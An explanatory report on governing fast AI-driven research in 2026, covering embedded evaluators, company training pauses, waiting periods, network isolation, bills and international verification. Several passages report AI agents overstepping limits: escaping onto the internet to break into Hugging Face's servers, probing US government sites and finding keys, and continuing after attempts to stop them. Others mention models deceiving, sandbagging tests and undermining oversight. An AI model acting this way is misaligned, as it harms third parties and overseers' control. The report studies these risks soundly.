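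Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). This is an improvement on the older terms, which included a veto and still applied to METR's October review of misalignment risk. Anthropic can still require redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish than METR.

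METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is one example of what such access can produce. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time for 11 weeks.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it had redacted most of the key evidence to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

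Anthropic's reason is legitimate, but the best evidence that AI is speeding up research will often be a description of how it does so, which a competitor would want. So the closer a company gets to an intelligence explosion, the more of the evidence it will have good reason to hide. A government examiner could read all of it without publishing any, as bank examiners do. The public would still have to trust the examiner, but the examiner wouldn't be there at the company's invitation.

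### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
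| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

The four subjects are sensible, and they include models that only OpenAI's staff use. But OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of the four subjects is how much AI is accelerating OpenAI's research. METR studied that subject at Anthropic, and it matters most for detecting an intelligence explosion.

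Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Starting in early December, Transluce staff have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem) and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

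Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is probably the most damaging restriction, because a company's newest internal models are the most likely to be doing its research. If Transluce found a serious fault in one, it could tell OpenAI but not the public, at least until OpenAI released the model. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a model's release, but a delay doesn't stop the company from using the model internally.

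Apollo Research has more time. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but cannot ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Under a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

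The rule protects OpenAI from rumours. It would matter little if a document proved the claim, but it matters much more when the only evidence is a person's account. If an engineer says that managers ignored a warning that nobody wrote down, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

OpenAI staff also need to be on an approved list to talk freely with Apollo Research's team. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you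 find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge, which seems right. It is still better than what OpenAI offered a year earlier, because assessors can now publish over OpenAI's objections, within limits. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and sample contracts required its written approval before they published anything.

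The next table sets the voluntary schemes beside the two government ones.

| | Nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as plant staff, by law | All the bank's affairs, by law | Close to that of the company's own risk team, by agreement | Selected models, records and staff, by agreement |
| Right to publish | Agency publishes most reports | Reports confidential; formal orders usually public | Company has no veto | Yes, but Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
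| Redaction | Agency decides, under the law | Agency decides, under the law | Company can require it | Company can ask for confidential material to come out |
| Pay | Government salary, funded mostly by industry fees | Same | No payment, but free use of AI models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Power to stop work | Agency can order a shutdown | Agency can order a bank to stop a practice | None | None |

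### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. OpenAI announced on 9 October, five weeks before it introduced its assessors, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

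OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

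Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an outside evaluator could still send the wrong document or use the wrong channel. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on details that are not public, such as what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR will probably hesitate to tell METR anything awkward, even if the rules allow it.

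Government inspectors have an advantage over private evaluators because American law protects nuclear and bank workers who report problems to the regulator. California's SB 53 gives some AI company staff similar protection when they report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators. An employee could therefore have more legal protection when writing to California's attorney general than when talking to a METR researcher working inside the company.

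### Capture, leaks and scarce experts

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too close to the company and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

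METR's record suggests some independence. Although it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, it thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. An organisation that only wanted to please its host would probably have left that out. Still, METR now works inside two rival companies, either of which could decline to invite it back, and that pressure would be strongest when METR had something alarming to report.

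Goodfire's position is more awkward. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire declined. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of an independent check.

Government employment doesn't prevent capture either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners based at Wells Fargo while the bank's staff were opening accounts customers had not requested. The agency concluded in a 2017 review that it had missed chances to act. Rotating examiners helps, as do limits on moving between jobs at the regulator and the companies it oversees. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, and OpenAI's scheme includes conflict-of-interest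 disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Companies worry about leaks, and they have some reason to. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for running public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR caught attackers probing its public systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

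If the examiners work on the company's own equipment, the secret data can stay on the company's systems. Six examiners are also a small addition to a company with thousands of staff. But they will remember what they learn, and someone who learns how one company trains its models may work at a competitor's office the next month. A single government agency covering every company would have the same problem on a larger scale.

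Finding enough qualified people may be the hardest part. A regulator that wanted 12 examiners at each of five companies would need 60 people who could judge frontier research, and the companies would like to hire most of them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments fund outside measurement. This would help, but training takes years.

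A small team with the right access can find a lot. Earlier in 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. AI can also do some of the reading, and METR used most of the free model time it got from Anthropic for data analysis. But examiners who rely on a company's own models to search its records have to consider that the models might miss something or hide it.

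### What a law could add

Under the voluntary schemes, a company decides who comes in, what they see and when they leave. Transluce's first six weeks end in January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment early that year but have not settled the details. A company that doesn't want examiners can choose not to invite any, even though it may be the one that most needs them.

A law could require continuing access, protect employees who speak to an examiner and make it an offence to mislead one. It could also let the regulator order a company to fix a fault or stop a particular activity. The power to give such orders matters more as research speeds up. METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its November report a week later. At ten times today's pace, a company would make more than two years' worth of progress in those 12 weeks, so an examiner who could only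 publish would be describing systems the company had already replaced.

Government supervisors would see the most capable AI systems before almost anyone else, and a government could use their reports to help a favoured company or to take the technology for itself. Private auditors would reduce that danger, but if companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they do in financial accounting, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. As a compromise, a regulator could assign private auditors and pay them from a levy on all frontier companies. The auditors would report to the regulator, which alone could order changes, and no company could drop an auditor for writing an unwelcome report.

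## Ways to slow or pause automated research, at home and between states

A regulator that can order changes also needs to know which orders would work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could set conditions for further research, limit how fast capabilities grow, prepare to pause particular jobs in data centres, and require companies to keep some systems on isolated networks. They also want ways to check whether companies and countries are keeping to an agreement to slow down.

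Companies tried a few of these measures themselves in 2026. OpenAI's training pauses and the best-known call by a company head to slow down came before the 28 September warning, and there is no evidence that the warning caused later steps.

### What companies would do with the time

Anthropic's chief executive made that call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

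Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training AI models but take long enough to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators embedded in the companies would confirm that they had. The next step would be common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei noted that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, even for a good reason.

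He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when an open letter asked for one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so safety researchers have something to study. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when to slow down, since researchers will be able to learn even more from next year's models.

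Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and says Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. A company gives up little by agreeing in principle, because it would benefit if its rivals slowed down. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

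### Conditions for continuing

The mildest proposed measure lets research continue if the company meets certain conditions. Chan and colleagues mention robust monitoring of automated research and consultation with a wider group of people. For example, a company might have to show that its monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts before it gives a stronger model more of the research. If they caught only 60%, the company would keep using the older model while it fixed the monitors. Companies would have a reason to develop good safeguards early, because those that had them would lose almost no time.

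OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own training until its safeguards improved. On 18 August it said it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to deploy. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and test results suggesting that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra the next month, so the pause probably didn't delay the model for long.

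OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

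OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Both pauses show that a frontier company can stop important training when it wants to. But OpenAI set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met it. A regulator would need a condition that outsiders could check, such as a minimum detection rate in planted tests.

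Anthropic has slowed some of its work without waiting for an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one, which is the step that bears most directly on automated research.

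According to Parekh, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Parekh explains that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or stop internal training. Under the last principle, a company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety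 and security had improved to match.

### A limit on speed

Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. Such a limit is stricter, because even a company with excellent safeguards would have to stop when it reached it.

The regulator would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate. One candidate is a combined benchmark score. Another, which Parekh says OpenAI has proposed, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But a model could become much better at hacking while its average score hardly moved. Companies also can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and they could make it look weaker by training it to do badly on the tests.

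Amodei's proposed waiting period needs less measurement. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could then lengthen the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the proposal in full.

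Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait later.

The table shows the most each wait could slow a company, assuming nobody makes progress on the next model during the wait.

| Time needed to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
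|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.2 times as long | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 10 days | 2.4 times | 7 times | 10 times |

A fixed wait would slow companies little at today's pace but much more in an intelligence explosion, when they might otherwise build new models every few weeks. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four rounds of the feedback loop a year, however good its AI researchers became. This is an advantage over rules that officials would have to keep tightening. But the wait would not limit how much a model improved in each round, so progress could still accelerate if the gains kept growing.

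The actual slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because the older models would continue doing research. A company might also release many small updates and argue that none was significantly more capable than the last. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. For example, a tool that finds faults in training runs makes models safer, but it also helps the company build better ones.

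Häggström finds even the legal wait of 60 to 90 days inadequate and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait almost worthless. He assumes, generously in his view, that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, far short of the "year or two" that Amodei wanted for safety research. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half, which reaches the lower end of that range.

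Part of Amodei's reply is that the other companies aren't waiting. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay whether or not anyone else does. He supports SURA (Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness), a position that people worried about AI risk debated in late 2026. A post titled *Against SURA* opposed the position, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it.

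### Pausing jobs and cutting connections

Conditions and waiting periods are for planned decisions, but in an emergency officials might need to stop research within hours without switching off the AI services that hospitals and businesses use. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to work with data centre operators and AI companies on procedures for responding to incidents, including ways to pause specific AI R&D workloads.

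They cite *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, which explains why hardware is a convenient place to intervene. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and whoever runs them can cut off a user's access. A large training run is also fairly easy to recognise, because it uses thousands of connected chips for weeks.

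Automated research is harder to identify. To a data centre operator, a million AI agents working on better algorithms may look much like a million customers asking a chatbot for help with their code. The operator knows who is renting the chips but usually not what the jobs are for. The company renting them would have to label its research jobs in advance, and someone would have to check the labels.

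OpenAI's August pause shows that a company can pause one large training run while others continue. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a run can usually resume without losing much work. Stopping agents that are already misbehaving can be harder. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way to continue after the company first tried to stop them. A company could test its off switch with regular drills that time how long it takes to stop every research agent.

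Network isolation would make a pause less urgent. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to run certain tests and research systems on suitably isolated networks, such as air-gapped ones, which have no connection to outside networks. This would help prevent anyone, including the AI system, from sending out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or sensitive research results. It would also help contain a system that tries to escape.

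The Hugging Face incident shows why it matters how well the machines are isolated. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet. If the machines had not been connected to any outside network, the agents would have found it much harder to reach Hugging Face.

A less drastic option is to limit how much data can leave the network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, sending out the whole model would take nearly three years. But the idea behind a much better training method might fit on a single page, so this limit protects weights far better than research results.

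Full isolation also slows research, because agents can't look up papers or download software unless someone copies the material across first. Anthropic has taken a step toward isolation by creating restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Parekh. Government rules would probably have to allow such intermediate arrangements for everyday research and require air gaps only for the riskiest tests.

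### The bills in Congress

No American law yet gives officials these powers. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

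Amodei's November principles are tougher on all three points. He wants government or licensed testers who can block internal training as well as releases. He also says federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying such a law should not protect companies from liability for the harm they cause. The principles are only an outline, and their effect would depend heavily on how a bill words them, as the leaked bill shows.

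Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that the ban would cover existing systems (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026). In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

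A narrower ban would still have to define what it prohibits. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used AI to filter data and make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, an AI system would build its successor, which would build another, without any human involvement or understanding. Banning the whole range would stop ordinary engineering, while banning only the extreme end would have no effect until AI systems were doing nearly all of the work. The waiting period is an attempt to set a threshold between the two ends.

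All of these powers could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. If the law required "adequate" safety measures, officials could do this covertly by approving one company's plans in a week and spending three months asking the others for more information. Even a one-month lead could become a large one in an intelligence explosion, so small favours could be very valuable.

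The leaked bill's court requirement would have made such favouritism harder, because a judge would have to see the evidence. It would also have made legitimate orders slower and rarer, since proof of an imminent catastrophe may arrive too late to act on. Congress could instead let the regulator order a short pause at once and require a court to approve any extension. It could also set the same published thresholds for every company and make the regulator explain each decision in writing. Amodei's waiting period would especially need such safeguards, because its long discretionary extension would let the agency lengthen the wait for one company's model and not another's.

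### Checking that others have slowed down

A company or country that slows down will want proof that its rivals have done the same. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research into verification and prepare ways to provide that proof.

They cite *Verifying international agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which describes six largely separate approaches to verification. Some rely on security features built into AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them. Others rely on people, such as whistleblower protections. Using several at once would make cheating harder, because even if a country fooled the devices, one of its engineers might still report it.

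Physical inspection would help too. If a company used 5% of its chip racks for forbidden research, inspectors who checked 50 racks at random would have a 92% chance of picking at least one rack used for it. They would also have to recognise the research without learning the company's secrets. One idea is for the company to keep a tamper-proof record of each job, so that inspectors can rerun small parts of the job on a machine both sides trust and check that the results match.

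Verification works best for large declared data centres. A country might hide a smaller one, and software progress would make small ones more useful every year. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now will need about 16,000 in a year. In an explosion ten times as fast, that drop would take about five weeks. A verification system that inspects only the largest sites would therefore become obsolete during an explosion, when governments would need it most. An agreement to slow down would be much easier to check if it took effect early, while forbidden research still takes a lot of hardware.

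### Hotlines, threats and war games

States can reduce the danger of conflict without agreeing on any limits. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments share information about incidents and develop norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion. Condon reported that U.S. President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

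A hotline could be useful soon. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a state attack. A quick call explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, but the American government would first have to know what had happened. OpenAI took 12 days to announce that its agents had entered Hugging Face's servers, and a hotline would have helped little in that time unless the company had traced them sooner.

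Deterrence is riskier. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Chan and colleagues cite on this point, describes deterrence by sabotage. Each major power would expect its rivals to disable any project that seemed close to giving it dominance, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with physical attacks on data centres, so no country would attempt one.

This resembles nuclear deterrence, but governments can detect a missile launch much more easily than faster software research. False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. If there were a 5% chance that a rival's intelligence explosion had begun, and the warning signs appeared in 90% of real cases and 10% of other cases, about two-thirds of alarms would be false. A country that sabotaged a data centre on such evidence would probably be attacking ordinary research, and the victim might see the attack as the start of a war.

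Clear warnings could make this less likely, but only if they are specific. For example, a government might say in advance that it would respond to a tenfold increase in the chips running AI researchers, first by asking for an explanation.

War games are an inexpensive way to find weaknesses in such plans. Besides RAND's exercise on a surprise in cyberspace, Chan and colleagues cite Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise based on its *AI 2027* scenario. Players act as governments and AI companies and react as AI advances. An official might discover that nobody in the room has the authority to pause a data centre or knows whom to call in Beijing. The results are poor forecasts, because the designers decide how fast the AI improves and players risk nothing by being aggressive.

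### Declarations, Washington and Beijing

In September, heads of state issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

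Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). A year is quick for international diplomacy, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation the speed of progress doubles twice in just over a year. Guterres's appeal is also not binding. The Paris Call's incident alerts are closer to a measure that could work during an intelligence explosion, though the two countries that matter most would not receive them.

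The American government has resisted slowing down. After meeting Xi, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. In early November, he accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). The administration has been more open to scrutiny. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

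China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Chinese officials evidently know about the danger, but neither the announcement nor the essay is an offer to slow down. A government can support safety standards at home while trying to catch up as quickly as possible.

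### Whether slowing down hands the lead to rivals

The main objection to these measures is that careless companies and countries would overtake the careful ones that slowed down. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

How long a company can pause without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its American rivals by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

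A country that slows down alone can gain extra time before a rival catches up, but only about as much as its lead. For instance, if the United States were nine months ahead and slowed to half speed while China continued at full speed, China would catch up after 18 months, and American researchers would have gained nine months for safety work. That is well worth having but less than the year or two Amodei thinks they need, so he is right that the plan eventually requires coordination with China.

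Trump's own claim that America leads "by a lot" is also an argument for some slowing down, because a larger lead gives the country more time to spend on safety. The objection to slowing down is much stronger if the lead is only a few months.

The calculation also assumes that a follower would maintain its speed when the leader slowed. But a rival that copies the leader's methods, or trains on the outputs of the leader's models, would have less to learn from, so it would catch up more slowly and might never pass the leader. The size of this effect depends on how original Chinese research is, and it would not help the leader against a rival that was already level.

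Amodei also answers that the United States can hold China back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and wants to keep export controls on chips. Export controls would matter even in a software-driven explosion, because the number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips. Under the growth equation, if the speed of progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a country with a fifth of the chips would start at about a fifth of the speed. But tighter controls also give China less reason to cooperate and more reason to fear that it is about to fall permanently behind.

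Investors are another obstacle for the companies. The Straits Times saw the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure on AI labs to keep releasing models. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the morning of 30 November they were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not punish the company for a six-week delay. They might react differently if Anthropic had to wait 90 days after every new model and OpenAI did not.

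A law that applied to every American company would remove that fear at home. Abroad, the United States could offer to adopt a longer wait if China did the same, and return to the shorter one if China refused or broke the agreement. American companies would then lose little from the offer. China would need to believe it could detect an American company secretly using its newest model, and the United States would need the same confidence about China.

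## Why company scientists signed the warning

A company that expects its rivals to overtake it may keep going even if its own scientists think everyone is moving too fast. At least five of the September warning's 22 authors are in that position, having held posts in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta.

### Who the authors are

| Group | Authors |
|---|---|
| Turing Award winners | Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto, Vector Institute), Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Université de Montréal, LawZero), Andrew Barto (University of Massachusetts Amherst) |
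| People with company posts | Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Anton Korinek (University of Virginia, Anthropic), Dawn Song (University of California, Berkeley; also Meta) |
| Other computer scientists | Thore Graepel (University College London), Philip Torr (Oxford), Sheila McIlraith (Toronto, Vector Institute), Jeff Clune (British Columbia, Vector Institute) |
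| Law, philosophy, economics and policy | Alan Chan and Sam Manning (GovAI), Christoph Winter (Cambridge, Institute for Law & AI), Hilary Greaves (Oxford), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Ben Bariach (Oxford), Girish Sastry (Guidelight), Tom Davidson (Forethought), Daniel Eth (AI Policy Institute), Sören Mindermann (Cambridge) |

Korinek and Hammond are economists, Greaves is a philosopher and Winter is a legal scholar. Chan and Winter are listed first and Mindermann last, positions that often go to the people who did or led most of the work. The company scientists therefore probably added their names and expertise to an argument that policy researchers had largely written.

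The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, as Stan reported, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. Chan and colleagues list Song's affiliation only as Berkeley. But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, lists Song as a vice-president of AI research at Meta. If Song still held that post in September, the paper should have disclosed this, since it recommends rules for companies like Meta.

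No author lists an affiliation with Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese AI company, but scientists there may still share the warning's concerns. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The July statement also has senior signatories from Google and Meta. The absence of Chinese companies matters more, because any agreement to slow down would eventually need them.

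### What they had said before

Seven of the 22, including Hinton, Bengio and Song but not Pachocki, Clark or Horvitz, had already co-written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* that Chan and colleagues cite.

As Olson noted, Hinton has been one of the most outspoken people on AI's dangers since leaving Google, and has talked about job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a post on 3 October, he noted how recently many leading researchers had come to think an intelligence explosion could be near. Clark and Pachocki had already given detailed reasons for that change of mind.

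In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark gave a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark called this a "reluctant" view, based mainly on public information. The September paper is more cautious and gives no probability.

Clark's evidence consists of benchmarks, and he admits that each has flaws. In one, an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, the test of post-training, the best systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had made.

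These scores don't measure whether AI can have important new ideas, and in May Clark thought it could not yet invent radical ones. He argued that it may not need to, because most progress in AI comes from making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI systems that could do this routine engineering could keep improving themselves, though more slowly than systems with original ideas. This is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on how much of the remaining work is routine.

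Clark also worried that small faults in alignment could build up. If a method were 99.9% accurate in each generation of AI systems, and the errors compounded, it would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Real errors might not compound like this because developers could correct some of them, though developers would have less time to do so in an intelligence explosion.

In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went further than Clark in calling for action. He wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards,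 which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Before the September paper appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had called for companies to start slowing down voluntarily. That goes further than the paper, which proposes that governments be able to slow AI research.

### Building what they warn about

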